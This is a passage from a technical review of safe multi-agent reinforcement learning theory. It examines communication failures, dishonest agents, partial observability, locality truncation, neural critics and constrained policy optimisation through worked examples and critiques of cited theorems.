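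The wording of a.4 also leaves gaps. "The past" includes the current state and actions, so if the danger is part of the state, such as a room full of smoke, the past may already determine the reward. Then a.4 holds trivially, although the bias is the same. The proof avoids this problem only because it also applies the column condition given the past. The proof also requires the weights to be independent of the next state, because each agent's correction depends on that state as well as on the reward.

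*Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) states a clearer condition for a variant of the algorithm. The weights may depend on the state and the actions, but for each combination of the two, the columns of the weight matrix must sum to one on average, the average graph must be connected, and the weights must be independent of everything else. Links may therefore fail more often in smoke, as long as the failures don't favour one agent's estimates over another's and every agent has some chance of reaching the rest in every state.

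### When the agents' choices change the graph

Agents' positions often determine which of them can communicate, and their policies determine their positions, so a team can learn policies that cut off its own communication. *Distributed Convex Optimization with State-Dependent (Social) Interactions over Random Networks* (2024) lists mobile robots and wireless networks among the systems whose links depend on the agents' states, and says that designing algorithms for such networks is still a challenge.

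Lobel, Ozdaglar and Feijer (2010), in *Distributed Multi-Agent Optimization with State-Dependent Communication*, analysed a simpler problem, in which agents jointly minimise a sum of private convex costs. Each agent steps along the slope of its own cost and averages its estimate with its neighbours' estimates. Two linked agents may become less likely to communicate as their estimates move apart. At large distances, their probability of communicating is assumed only to be at least proportional to 1/distance^C, for a constant C. If the estimates represent physical positions, this describes a radio signal that fades with distance.

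Constant step sizes can provably fail when agents communicate less often as their estimates move apart. Suppose two agents must agree on a number x ≥ 0 that minimizes their total cost. The first agent's cost is −x and the second's is 2x, so the total is x and the best choice is 0. If the probability that the link works falls as 1/distance^C with C > 1, then with probability one the agents eventually stop communicating for good, and the first agent's estimate grows forever. For example, suppose C is 2, the step size is 1, and the second agent is already at 0. Once the two estimates are 10 apart, there is a 90% chance that the agents never exchange another message.

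One fix is to shrink the steps quickly enough that the agents can't drift apart before messages get through. A step size of 1/(k log k) at step k satisfies the condition of Lobel and colleagues, and with it both agents converge to the best choice. But the steps soon become so small that all those from the millionth to the trillionth add up to about 0.69. Zhang and colleagues used a critic step size of 1/t^0.65 in their simulations, which shrinks too slowly to satisfy the condition.

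The other solution is to confine the estimates to a bounded region. This limits how far apart they can be, so the chance of contact never falls below some minimum, and Lobel and colleagues can prove convergence with weaker conditions on the steps. The equivalent for robots is to keep them in an area that their radios can cover. This seems more practical, but it rules out policies that would send a robot out of range for a good reason. Both results assume that the rows and columns of the weight matrix sum to one in every round, so they don't cover the biased broadcasts described above.

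### Late messages and one-way links

The theorems for networked agents discussed so far assume that each round's messages arrive in that round. Suppose two agents each average their own current estimate with the other's estimate from τ rounds ago. While both estimates are rising, the delayed estimates are lower than the current ones and reduce the average. For small steps, this slows learning by a factor of 1 + τ/2, so a delay of eight rounds makes it five times slower. The agents still reach the correct average if the delay is fixed and the weights are balanced. Proofs that allow for delays commonly treat a message in transit as an extra agent that only relays, and they require a maximum delay. The extra agents lengthen the paths in the graph, so the bound on disagreement gets worse as the maximum delay grows.

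One-way links cause a different problem by giving some agents' estimates more weight than others'. Suppose agent 1 can send to agents 2 and 3, agent 2 can send only to agent 3, and agent 3 can send only to agent 1. Each agent repeatedly averages its own estimate with those it receives, weighting them equally. If they start with 3, 6 and 12, they agree on 6.67 instead of the true average, 7. The error is small here, but agent 2's estimate counts for 22% of the result instead of 33%, so if only agent 2 has accidents, the team underestimates them by a third.

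Push-sum methods correct this by giving each agent a second number, which starts at 1. In each round, every agent splits both of its numbers equally among itself and the agents that can hear it, then adds up the shares of each number that it receives. Each agent's estimate is its first number divided by its second. In the example, the agents' first numbers tend to 7, 4.67 and 9.33 and their second numbers to 1, 0.67 and 1.33, so all three ratios tend to 7.

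Push-sum requires every sender to know how many agents can hear it, which is difficult when messages get lost. Some agents' second numbers can also become very small. In a chain of 20 agents where each can send only to the next one and to the first, the last agent's second number falls to about 0.00003. The agent divides its first number by its second, so any error in the first gets multiplied by about 30,000. Bounds for push-sum methods divide by the smallest second number, so for an unfavourable graph they can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

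### Fewer and shorter messages

Agents can save bandwidth and power by transmitting only when they have something new to report. In *Multiagent Safe Reinforcement Learning by Decentralized Event-Triggered Min-Max Optimization* (Otani, Hayashi and Inuiguchi, 2026), each agent compares its current policy parameters and Lagrange multipliers with the values it last sent. It transmits only if either has changed by more than a threshold. Until then, its neighbours keep using the old values.

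An experiment tested this with three agents on a 4 × 4 grid, where each move costs 1, falling off a cliff costs 5, and two slippery cells carry a 10% risk of a fall. With a threshold of 50/√t at step t, each agent sent over 60% fewer messages than with a threshold of zero, and the loss still declined steadily. With the safety constraint, an agent learned a longer route that avoids the slippery cells, at a cost of 6. Without it, the agent learned a shorter route at a cost of 4. The constraint doesn't seem to explain this difference, because it caps the expected cost at 6 and the short route averages only about 5.8 even with the slips counted.

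The simulation is also better evidence for the method than the theorem is. The theorem assumes that all the thresholds add up to a finite total, but thresholds of 50/√t add up to about 100√t, which grows without limit. The theorem bounds the average squared gradient of a smoothed objective. However long the agents train, this bound stays above 24ℓLD, where ℓ limits how fast the gradient changes, L limits its size and D limits the distances involved. The same constants imply that the squared gradient can never exceed 4ℓLD, whatever the agents have learned, so the bound doesn't show that they get close to a good policy.

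Event-triggered communication has a further drawback for safety because an agent cannot tell whether a silent neighbour has crashed or its estimates have barely changed. Regular short signals that only confirm an agent is still running would distinguish the two cases, but they would offset some of the reduction in communication.

Agents can also shorten each message by rounding the numbers in it. (A task-assignment method discussed later needs only one bit per message.) But rounding can stop the averaging before the agents agree. Suppose the four agents in a line, with costs of 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.4, round their estimates to one decimal after each step. After the first step they hold 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, and later steps don't change these numbers. The first two agents wrongly estimate that the team meets its budget of 0.1, although the graph is connected and no message was lost.

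Random rounding avoids this problem. An agent rounds 0.13 up to 0.2 with probability 0.3 and down to 0.1 otherwise, so the rounded number is correct on average. Unless the rounding becomes finer over time, the noise it adds doesn't fade, and a convergence bound keeps an error term that grows with the size of the rounding step.

### Faulty and dishonest agents

All of these problems can occur even when every agent follows the algorithm. Zhang and colleagues list robustness against malicious attacks among the advantages of their decentralized method because it has no central controller to attack, but any agent in the network can still mislead the others.

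Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, proved this for a discounted version of the second 2018 algorithm. One self-interested agent learns from its own rewards and sends its estimates as usual, but ignores what the others send. With probability one, every agent's estimates then converge to those of the self-interested agent, and the whole team learns policies for that agent's objective. As in the earlier example where one of two agents ignores its messages, this happens because the columns of the weight matrix are no longer balanced.

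In one experiment, five agents with neural networks trained on a 6 × 6 grid for 200 episodes. Each agent had a target cell and lost reward for its distance from the target and for collisions. All five could communicate. Without an attacker, every agent learned a nearly optimal policy. When one agent was an attacker, it did well and the other four did much worse. In the final positions shown for one run, only the attacker had reached its target.

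A faulty agent can cause this without anyone intending harm. If it keeps sending the same old estimate, it too is ignoring the messages it receives. If its last estimate of the team's cost was 0, it pulls everyone's estimate toward 0.

A common defence is the trimmed mean. Each agent discards the H largest and H smallest values it receives for each parameter, where H is the largest number of bad agents it has to tolerate, and averages the rest. Wu and colleagues used this in a fully decentralized method in 2021. Figura and colleagues show in their paper on resilient consensus why it can still fail when estimates have several parameters. In their example, three honest agents have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in one state and −3, −2 and −1 in another, and they fit a line with two parameters. A fourth agent always sends 5 and −10. Trimming keeps each parameter within limits, but together the parameters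 put the honest agents' estimate for the first state above 3, higher than any of their actual rewards, which average 2.

Their own method reduces each neighbour's message to a single number before trimming. All the agents share the same features, so an agent can estimate from a neighbour's parameters how large a correction the neighbour made in the current situation. The agent then trims and averages these estimates instead of the parameters. A bad agent can send any parameters, but they affect other agents only through this one number.

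They prove that the honest agents' estimates then agree and stay bounded, and that their policies converge to a neighbourhood of a local optimum. The result needs several further conditions:

- Each honest agent has at most H bad neighbours, and it has to know H in advance.
- The network is (2H+1)-robust. This means that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with 2H+1 or more neighbours outside its group.
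- For the result about policies, the bad agents' own behaviour eventually stops changing.

The second condition requires many links. The line of four is only 1-robust, so it can't tolerate one bad agent. Even if everyone can talk to everyone, a team needs at least 4H+1 members to be (2H+1)-robust, which means five agents for one bad agent and thirteen for three. Removing a bad agent's influence completely would require even more agents. Figura and colleagues cite a result that, when agents average lists of numbers, the number of reliable agents must grow with the number of bad agents times the length of the list.

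The guarantee also covers only the messages that bad agents send. They can still act as they please, and the honest agents learn the best response they can find to that behaviour. If a hijacked vehicle keeps ramming the others, the theorem guarantees at most that the others will learn a reasonably good response to being rammed.

Trimming can make a team less safe even when every agent is honest. Suppose five fully connected agents have costs of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 2, because collisions happen only where the fifth agent is. The true mean is 0.4. With H = 1, the other four discard the fifth agent's report as an outlier and still estimate a cost of 0. An honest agent that is the only one to meet a danger sends the same messages as a liar that invents one, so no rule for combining messages can tell them apart. The team could instead act on the highest cost that any agent reports, but then a single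 liar could stop all work. As with a faulty collision sensor, only separate evidence can show whether the danger is real, for instance from a second robot that can see the same place.

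## What happens when agents see only part of the state and learn with neural networks?

A second robot can confirm a danger only if it can see the place where the danger is. Most of the theorems discussed so far avoid this problem by assuming that every agent sees the full state and all agents' actions.

### What the agents have to see

The 2018 algorithm of Zhang, Yang and colleagues is decentralized only in that the agents keep their rewards and policies private. Each agent's critic still needs the full state and the joint action.

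Newer theorems keep this assumption for the same reason. In *Finite-Time Global Optimality Convergence in Deep Neural Actor-Critic Methods*, Zhang, Oh and colleagues (2025) say that it is not always restrictive, and give the example of devices on a shared radio channel that can hear one another transmit. This example works less well for the state than for actions, since a device can't hear how many packets are waiting in another device's queue. They also mention robots, drones and vehicles that can observe one another, but this doesn't cover cases where a wall hides one robot from another.

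Networked agents could share their observations, but their consensus messages carry critic parameters. These are still useful if they arrive late, whereas observations have to arrive before the next action. In a line of ten robotic vehicles, a message takes nine hops to travel from one end to the other. At 20 milliseconds per hop, this takes 180 milliseconds, during which a vehicle moving at 20 metres per second travels 3.6 metres.

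### The same view, different situations

An agent with a partial view can't treat what it sees as a Markov state. Suppose a delivery robot's camera can't distinguish open junctions from blind ones. Driving on earns 1 at an open junction and −10 on average at a blind one, while waiting earns 0 at both. If 95% of the junctions are open, driving on earns 0.45 on average, so the robot learns to drive on at every junction, including the blind ones.

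Memory might help the robot, for instance if it passes a warning sign ten steps before each blind junction. The critics in the standard theorems have no memory, because a Markov state makes it unnecessary. The average of 0.45 also depends on the robot's own policy. If the robot takes a route where 15% of the junctions are blind, the average falls to −0.65, even though the camera image and the action are the same.

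Teammates that are still learning cause a similar shift. Suppose all junctions are alike, and the danger comes from another vehicle, which waits 95% of the time. Driving on earns the robot 1 if the other vehicle waits and −10 if it doesn't, so the average reward is again 0.45. If the other vehicle learns to wait only 80% of the time, the average falls to −1.2, and the robot's past experience is misleading.

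A critic that sees the joint action avoids much of this problem. It records 1 for "I drive, the other waits" and −10 for "we both drive", and these numbers stay correct however often the other vehicle waits. In longer tasks, though, the values also depend on what the other agents will do later. The 2018 proof handles this by requiring all policies to change much more slowly than the critics.

### How hard the planning problem becomes

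Planning is much harder for a team whose agents each see only part of the state, even if the designer knows exactly how the environment works. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; journal version 2002) studies two models. In a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), each agent chooses actions using only the history of its own observations. A Dec-MDP is the special case in which the agents' combined observations determine the state. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether any policy reaches a given total reward within a fixed number of steps that is smaller than the number of states.

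| Problem | What the agents see | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | The full state | P-complete: solvable in polynomial time |
| POMDP, one agent | Part of the state | PSPACE-complete: probably not solvable in polynomial time |
| Dec-MDP, three or more agents | Parts that together determine the state | NEXP-complete: certainly not solvable in polynomial time |
| Dec-POMDP, two or more agents | Parts that may leave some of the state unseen | NEXP-complete: certainly not solvable in polynomial time |

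An algorithm for a NEXP-complete problem most likely needs doubly exponential time in the worst case. The number of possible policies gives some idea why. With two possible observations per step, an agent can have 62 different histories within five steps. If it has two actions, it can assign them to these histories in 2⁶² ways, so two such agents have about 2 × 10³⁷ joint policies. A single agent can compress its history into a belief, a probability for each state, and plan from that. But a team member's best action also depends on what its teammates will do, which depends on observations it hasn't seen.

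The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle is to decide whether an n × n grid can be filled with tiles that all match their neighbours. The environment picks two cells at random and reveals one to each agent, bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile for its cell, and the team loses 1 if the two answers could not belong to the same valid tiling. The agents can guarantee zero loss only if a valid tiling exists. Revealing the cells takes 4·log₂ n steps, so a task of about 40 steps can encode a puzzle with a million cells.

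The result is about finding an exactly optimal policy in the worst case. In this construction, a single bad pair of cells lowers the team's expected reward by only 1/n⁴, which is about 10⁻¹² in the 40-step task. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a fast method for finding nearly optimal policies. Bernstein and colleagues point out that the problem is undecidable for tasks without a time limit, so no algorithm can solve every case.

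The comparison also shows how much communication can help. If the agents in a Dec-MDP could share all their observations instantly at every step, they would face an ordinary MDP. By assuming global observability, the convergence theorems in effect assume that agents can share observations this way.

### Influence that fades with distance

The main fix is to stop seeking the global optimum and use the structure of the agent network instead. In *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (2019), each agent has its own local state, which changes based only on nearby states and the agent's own action. Its policy also depends only on nearby states.

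Influence then travels at most one link per step. Suppose someone changes the states and actions of all agents more than κ links away from agent i. Agent i's rewards at steps 0 to κ stay the same, because the change hasn't reached it yet. From step κ + 1 onward, its rewards may differ by up to r per step, where rewards lie between 0 and r. Discounting limits the total difference to

rγ^(κ+1) + rγ^(κ+2) + … = rγ^(κ+1)/(1−γ).

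An agent can therefore ignore everything more than κ links away and make an error of at most this size. The argument does not require ergodicity or any condition on the transition probabilities other than locality. This is probably why later work, such as *Causality Meets Locality* (2025), keeps using it.

The bound depends on discounting. With the average-reward objective, later rewards count as much as early ones, so delay alone doesn't reduce a distant agent's influence. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) notes that the problem is intractable in the worst case and proves that influence decays with distance only under an extra condition on how strongly agents affect one another.

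Fast mixing can make influence fade more quickly than discounting alone. The 2019 paper shows that it lowers the decay factor per link from γ to γμ, where μ is below 1 and depends on the mixing rate. At γ = 0.99 and μ = 0.9, the factor is 0.891, and the accumulated decay reaches 0.01 at a radius of 39 links instead of 458. But systems with slow repairs mix slowly, so this improvement is least likely to apply where accidents have lasting effects.

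Some systems don't fit the model. In a power grid, a change in frequency reaches all generators almost at once, so influence crosses the whole network within one step unless the steps are extremely short.

### Policies that depend on neighbours

*Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the decay argument to safe learning. Each agent has its own reward and its own safety constraint, and the team maximises the average reward. An agent's policy may depend on the states and policy parameters of all agents within a coupling distance of κ_p links. Influence can then travel κ_p links per step, so it reaches distant agents sooner and discounting weakens it less.

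Each agent estimates its policy gradient from states and actions within 2κ_p links and from rewards and costs within κ + 2κ_p links. The error in this gradient is at most

2(R_f + λ_max·R_g)·B·N/(1−γ)² · γ^⌈(κ+1)/κ_p⌉.

Here R_f and R_g bound the size of the rewards and constraint signals, λ_max is the cap on the Lagrange multipliers, B bounds how strongly an action's log-probability can respond to a policy parameter vector, and N is the number of agents. The brackets around the exponent mean rounding up to a whole number. The table shows what is needed to reduce the last factor to 0.01, ignoring the constants.

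| Discount factor γ | κ needed if κ_p = 1 | Links from which rewards must arrive | κ needed if κ_p = 2 | Links from which rewards must arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 43 | 45 | 86 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 458 | 460 | 916 | 920 |

Many networks do not span 45 links, let alone 460. Once the radius covers the whole network, the error is zero, but every agent again needs information from the entire team.

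Methods that store a table of local values also need much more memory when the radius is large. On a line, a radius of 43 covers 87 agents. If each agent has four local states and two actions, the table has about 4 × 10⁷⁸ entries. A radius of three reduces this to about two million, which is practical, but the decay factor at γ = 0.9 is then 0.66.

Dai and colleagues tested their method on 25 devices in a 5 × 5 grid that share 16 radio access points. They used γ = 0.9 and κ = κ_p = 1, so the decay factor was 0.81. With the same constants, the true gradient has length at most (R_f + λ_max·R_g)·B·N/(1−γ)². The error bound is 1.62 times that maximum, so the theorem allows the estimated gradient to point the wrong way.

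In practice the error was probably much smaller, because the agents saw most of the network. They received rewards from up to three links away, which on this grid covers at least 16 of the 25 devices, and all 25 for the nine devices in the middle. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well truncation works in a network much wider than the agents' view.

Across 16 random seeds, the new method earned more reward than a method with independent policies and more than MAPPO-Lagrangian, a deep method described below. All three methods started over the transmission budget, and the new one was the first to get below it. But the tested policy was simpler than the theory allows. It took only the device's own queue as input and mixed in the neighbours' policy parameters with a weight of 0.1, so the experiment doesn't test the benefit of seeing neighbours' states.

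### The assumptions behind the coupled-policies result

Dai and colleagues' theorem replaces the assumption of global observability, but it has several other conditions. Rewards and constraint signals must be bounded, policies must vary smoothly with their parameters, and the communication links, combined over some fixed number of rounds, must connect all agents. The team must also visit every joint state and try every joint action there, again including the dangerous ones, with probabilities that stay above a fixed positive limit under all policies. The 25 devices have 2⁵⁰ joint states, so some of these probabilities must be tiny, but this doesn't make the error bound worse.

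The experiment breaks the model's condition that an agent's reward depends only on its own state and action, because a device's transmission fails if another device uses the same access point at the same time. This gap is probably minor, since extending the radius by one link should account for it.

The experiment's sample sizes also differ from the theorem's. To reach an accuracy of ε with probability 1 − δ, the theorem assumes that each update averages ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) batches, or about 184 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The experiment used four batches for the multipliers and one for the policy.

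The messages are also less local than the observations, because every agent keeps estimates of all other agents' policy parameters and multipliers, and neighbours exchange the whole list. This takes little communication when the policies are small tables. If each of 25 agents had a neural policy with a million weights, every message would contain about 25 million numbers.

The theorem shows that at least one of the policies produced during training is close to stationary, up to the truncation error, but it doesn't identify which one. Dai and colleagues also warn that a stationary point of the penalized problem may still violate the constraints.

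The decay argument also measures influence only in discounted reward. Suppose a fault at one substation spreads by one link per step and causes a loss of 1,000 when it reaches another substation 30 links away. At γ = 0.9, the loss counts as about 42 at the time of the fault. An agent that looks only ten links ahead ignores this loss. Under the theorem, this correctly counts as a small error compared with the largest possible values.

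### From linear critics to neural networks

The standard theorems use linear critics because nonlinear ones can diverge. Neural networks create another problem in a team, because averaging the networks' parameters doesn't average their predictions.

Averaging the weights of neural network critics can make correct predictions wrong. Suppose two agents each use the critic Q(x) = v·max(0, u·x), with weights u and v. One agent has u = 1 and v = 4, and the other has u = 4 and v = 1, so both correctly predict 4 for x = 1. After a consensus step averages their weights, both have u = v = 2.5 and wrongly predict 6.25. With linear critics, the prediction would have stayed at 4.

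Zhang, Oh and colleagues address this problem with a method in which each agent trains its neural critic on its own rewards for K steps before the agents average their critics' weights over several rounds. They note that training before averaging leaves a bias that no amount of averaging can remove. They bound this bias in their proof by comparing the averaged critic with a hypothetical central critic that learns from the team's mean reward.

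They prove that after T policy updates, the team's expected return is within order 1/T of the global optimum, plus several error terms. The proof still assumes global observability, bounded rewards, a weight matrix whose rows and columns each sum to one, and an ergodic chain. The setting has no safety constraints, and the environment returns to its starting state with probability 1 − γ at every step, so it recovers automatically from any accident.

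The networks in the theorem also behave differently from networks used in practice. After every step, the algorithm pulls the critic's weights back to within a small distance of their random starting values. Leaving constants aside, this distance is about 0.002 per layer for three layers of 1,000 units each, while the starting weights of a layer have a norm of about 1,400. A wide network that stays this close to its starting weights behaves almost like a linear model, which makes the proof possible. Extra width also tightens the bound very little. One error term shrinks as the width to the power −1/24, so halving it through width alone would take a network about 17 million times as wide.

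The claim of global optimality depends mainly on an error called ε_bias, which measures how well the gradient of the log joint policy can represent the team's advantage function. The advantage function gives the value of each joint action compared with the average. For a product policy, the gradient can represent only sums of separate contributions, one from each agent.

In the two-agent game from the beginning, the rewards are 2 for (a, a), 1 for (b, b) and 0 for a mismatch. If each agent chooses a one third of the time, the team earns 2/3 on average. That average stays the same if one agent switches to always choosing a or always choosing b, so the separate contributions are all zero, and so is the gradient. But (a, a) earns 4/3 more than the average, so ε_bias is at least 4/3, and the theorem's error term becomes large enough to allow for the lost reward.

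This term can't be small in this game, however large the neural networks are, because the misfit comes from agents choosing their actions independently. Zhang, Oh and colleagues' claim that the networks' approximation power keeps it small therefore fails here. Their result extends the theory to a restricted kind of neural critic, but it doesn't guarantee that the team escapes a poor solution in tasks that need close coordination.

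### Fixed steps and adaptive optimisers

Theorems that prove convergence with probability one usually require step sizes that shrink toward zero. Most deep learning in practice uses a step size that is fixed or shrinks only slightly, together with an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size.

With a fixed step size, estimates keep fluctuating no matter how much data the learner collects. If it estimates an average reward from samples with standard deviation 1, the error stays at about 0.23 with a step size of 0.1 and about 0.02 with a step size of 0.001. Whether these errors are acceptable depends on how much the actions differ in value.

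Fixed step sizes also help when teammates keep changing. With the step size of 1/t^0.65 that Zhang, Yang and colleagues used, a critic that has trained for a million steps needs about 5,500 more steps to adjust halfway to a change. With a fixed step size of 0.001, it needs about 700. The shrinking step sizes that the proof relies on therefore make a team slower to respond to changes late in training.

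Adaptive optimisers can cause a separate problem for consensus methods. If each agent rescales its own critic updates before averaging, an agent with large errors takes steps of about the same size as one with small errors. This resembles the earlier example in which three robots rescaled their slopes and sped up, even though one was getting hit. Neither the 2018 theorems nor those of Zhang, Oh and colleagues cover the adaptive optimiser Adam.

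Methods that look equivalent in theory can also perform differently in practice. Zhang, Oh and colleagues tested two forms of the policy gradient that are equal in expectation, one using the temporal-difference error and the other using the critic's estimate of the action's value. On a small coordination task, agents trained with the temporal-difference error learned steadily, while the rewards of those trained with the value estimate fell during training.

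### A guarantee at every update, and what the code does

In *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021) prove that the basic algorithm behind the best-known deep methods for safe multi-agent learning never lowers the expected reward and satisfies every cost limit after each update. The agents update one at a time, in random order. Each looks for a better policy among those that stay within the limits even under a pessimistic estimate of how much the update could raise the costs.

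The pessimistic estimate adds a penalty for how far the policy moves. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, in the state where the policy changes most, multiplied by 4γA/(1−γ)², where A is the largest cost advantage. At γ = 0.99 and A = 1, this factor is 39,600. If the team is 1 unit below its cost limit and the update is otherwise neutral for costs, an agent that chooses between two actions with equal probability can raise the probability of one action from 50% to at most about 50.4%.

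The theorem also requires every agent to see the full state and to know the exact advantage of every action in every state. The pseudocode allows an unsafe starting policy, but the guarantee can hold from the first policy onward only if that policy is safe.

Gu and colleagues derive two practical methods from this algorithm. Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO) uses sampled estimates, replaces the largest divergence with the average over visited states, and uses linear approximations of the objective and constraints. Gu and colleagues say that these approximations can produce a policy that breaks a limit, in which case MACPO takes a step that only reduces cost. MAPPO-Lagrangian uses Lagrange multipliers and clips large policy changes.

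Limiting the average policy change instead of the largest matters most in rare states. Suppose the average divergence may be at most 0.01, and the team visits a hazardous state once in 10,000 steps. A divergence of 5 in that state, nearly a complete reversal of the policy, adds only 0.0005 to the average.

Gu and colleagues tested both methods on simulated robots whose body parts were separate agents, and on a task in which two robot arms put a peg in a hole. Each experiment used five random seeds. Both methods started with unsafe policies and quickly brought the costs to zero or almost zero, while three methods without constraints kept violating the limits. One of these, HAPPO, earned at least as much reward as the safe methods on every task. The practical methods performed well, but the results don't confirm the theorem, because the methods violated the limits early in training and replaced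 most of the quantities in the proof with estimates.

### No communication and no guarantee

A more recent experiment drops nearly all the assumptions. In *Fully Decentralized and Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Control on Networks*, Rogalski and Welikala (2026) train four agents that never communicate, during training or afterwards. The agents move around graphs with 50, 100 or 200 nodes, of which 8, 17 or 32 are targets. At each step, the uncertainty about a target grows by 1 if no agent is there and falls by 1 if one is.

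Each agent sees only its own node and the adjacent ones. It keeps a map of what it has seen, and a neural network predicts the uncertainty elsewhere. The Adam optimizer trains the networks at a fixed learning rate of 0.001 for 100 episodes of 500 steps. A hand-written rule then removes moves toward nodes whose predicted uncertainty is below 90% of the highest prediction. The rule is named after the barrier functions of control theory, but it has no proof of safety. Rogalski and Welikala also say that fully decentralized methods lack convergence guarantees.

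| Method | Average uncertainty | Longest time between visits, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based method that sees everything | 1,128 | 277 |
| Decentralized agents | 1,736 | 1,177 |
| Central learner | 2,357 | 322 |
| Decentralized agents without the hand-written rule | 3,006 | at its maximum |
| Random moves | 3,006 | at its maximum |

The decentralized agents had 26.3% lower average uncertainty than the central learner, but they left some targets unattended for more than three times as long. The second measure matters more for safety because the rule is there to prevent neglect. Rogalski and Welikala suggest that the agents optimise a small area instead of exploring the whole graph, as one would expect when no agent sees all of it.

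There are three reasons to treat these numbers with caution. The central learner ran with only one random seed, while the others had three. The times between visits are longer than a 500-step run, and the paper doesn't explain why. Each target's uncertainty is capped at 100, which should limit the average over the three graphs to about 1,900, but several methods have higher values.

Without the hand-written rule, the agents did no better than random moves. This could mean that most of their performance comes from the rule. A run with the rule and an untrained policy would show how much the learning contributes, but the paper doesn't include one.

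Agents' observations can be wrong as well as incomplete. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, find that disturbing some agents' observations can raise a team's safety costs while its task reward looks normal. An operator who watches only the reward would miss this, so the costs need to be monitored separately, preferably with sensors that the agents' policies don't use.

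### Testing one assumption at a time

If a method works in one task without a given assumption, the assumption may still matter, because the task may be too easy to reveal the problem. For example, the 5 × 5 grid used by Dai and colleagues can't show what happens when influence travels much further than the agents' view. A poor result is also hard to interpret if the experiment breaks several assumptions. The neglected targets in the monitoring task could be due to the partial view, the lack of messages, the changing teammates, the neural networks or the hand-written rule.

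A more informative experiment would change one condition and keep the rest fixed. For example, researchers could increase the viewing radius from 1 to 49 on a line of 50 agents and compare the gradient errors with the bound. To study neural critics, they could train linear and neural critics with the same views, messages and step sizes, on a task small enough to compute the true values.

Rare failures would still be hard to detect. If a method stays within its cost limits in five out of five independent training runs, the probability that a new run fails could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This upper bound falls to 17% after 16 runs without a failure, and to below 1% after about 300.

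## What do safety constraints add to the assumptions?

A team can exceed its safety limits even if every agent sees the full state and no message gets lost. Theorems about constrained learning need further assumptions, mainly that some joint policy meets all the limits with some margin, and that penalizing violations leads to the same policy as forbidding them. The second assumption has been proved for a single agent, but it can be false for a team.

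### Safe Dec-PG

In Lu and colleagues' Safe Dec-PG (safe decentralized policy gradient), the agents jointly maximise their average discounted return while keeping the expected discounted sum of each agent's private safety signal above a private minimum. All agents see the full state and the joint action.

Every agent's return depends on the whole team's policy, so each agent keeps its own copy θᵢ of *all* the policy parameters. Let gᵢ(θᵢ) be the amount by which agent i's safety total falls short of its floor. The agent's local objective, which the policy update tries to lower, is

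fᵢ(θᵢ, λᵢ) = −(agent i's return) + λᵢ gᵢ(θᵢ),

where λᵢ is the agent's private Lagrange multiplier. In each iteration the agent makes three updates:

θᵢ ← Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ θⱼ − β ϑᵢ

ϑᵢ ← Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ ϑⱼ + (new gradient of fᵢ) − (previous gradient of fᵢ)

λᵢ ← P[(1 − ρμ) λᵢ + ρ gᵢ(θᵢ)]

Here W is the weight matrix, β and ρ are step sizes, and P moves the multiplier back into its allowed range.

The first update combines a consensus step with a step against ϑᵢ, the agent's estimate of the team's average gradient. The second update keeps this estimate current, which is called gradient tracking. Suppose two agents have gradients of 4 and −2 and use these as their initial estimates. After they average them equally, both estimates are 1, the true average. If the first agent's gradient then rises to 6, it adds the change of 2 to its estimate, and after the next averaging both estimates are 2, the new average.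 Without tracking, each agent would follow its own gradient and neglect the others' rewards and safety.

(The printed formula uses the same multipliers in both gradients and starts every ϑᵢ at zero. Taken literally, agents with identical copies and exact gradients would never move. Lu and colleagues presumably intend the usual form, which starts from the first gradient and also tracks changes in the multipliers.)

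The third update raises the multiplier when safety falls short, while the term with μ pulls it back toward zero. This pull adds curvature to an objective that is otherwise linear in the multiplier, and the proof needs that curvature to measure progress. The pull also leaves some violation, because the multiplier stops rising when gᵢ = μλᵢ. For example, if the task needs a multiplier of 10 and μ is 0.01, a shortfall of 0.1 remains. This shortfall shrinks toward zero because μ decreases like 1/√r at iteration r.

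The theorem makes four assumptions:

- A small change in the policy parameters causes at most a proportional change in the gradient of fᵢ and in gᵢ.
- The communication graph is connected. The rows and columns of W sum to one, and its second-largest eigenvalue is below 1.
- Fixed bounds cover the rewards, the safety signals and the gradients of the policies' log-probabilities.
- The Slater condition holds, meaning that some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare, and no multiplier exceeds a cap σ.

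The first assumption depends on the last, because the gradient of fᵢ includes λᵢ times the gradient of the safety total. A higher cap on λᵢ therefore lets the gradient change faster and worsens the constants in the bound.

In the rate log(N)/√N, N is the number of iterations, and each iteration must average over a number of simulated runs that grows like √N. Halving the gap takes about 16 times as many iterations and therefore about 64 times as many runs in total.

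In the navigation test with five agents, each iteration used ten runs, and each run stopped after 20 steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, steps 0 to 20 carry about 19% of the total discount weight, and covering 99% would take about 460 steps. Stopping early affects the gradient even more, because its formula multiplies each reward by a sum over all preceding actions, and this sum gets longer with time. The first 20 steps account for about 2% of the theorem's bound on the gradient's length. If the agents keep moving after step 20, a collision at step 30 has no effect on what they learn. The main text gives no collision counts, so the evidence of greater safety is that the agents kept further apart.

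### Stationary but unsafe

In symbols, the three-part gap that the theorem bounds, which is zero at a stationary point, is

G = ‖(1/n) Σ ∇fᵢ‖ + (1/n) Σ ‖λᵢ − P[λᵢ + gᵢ]‖ + (1/n) Σ ‖θᵢ − θ̄‖

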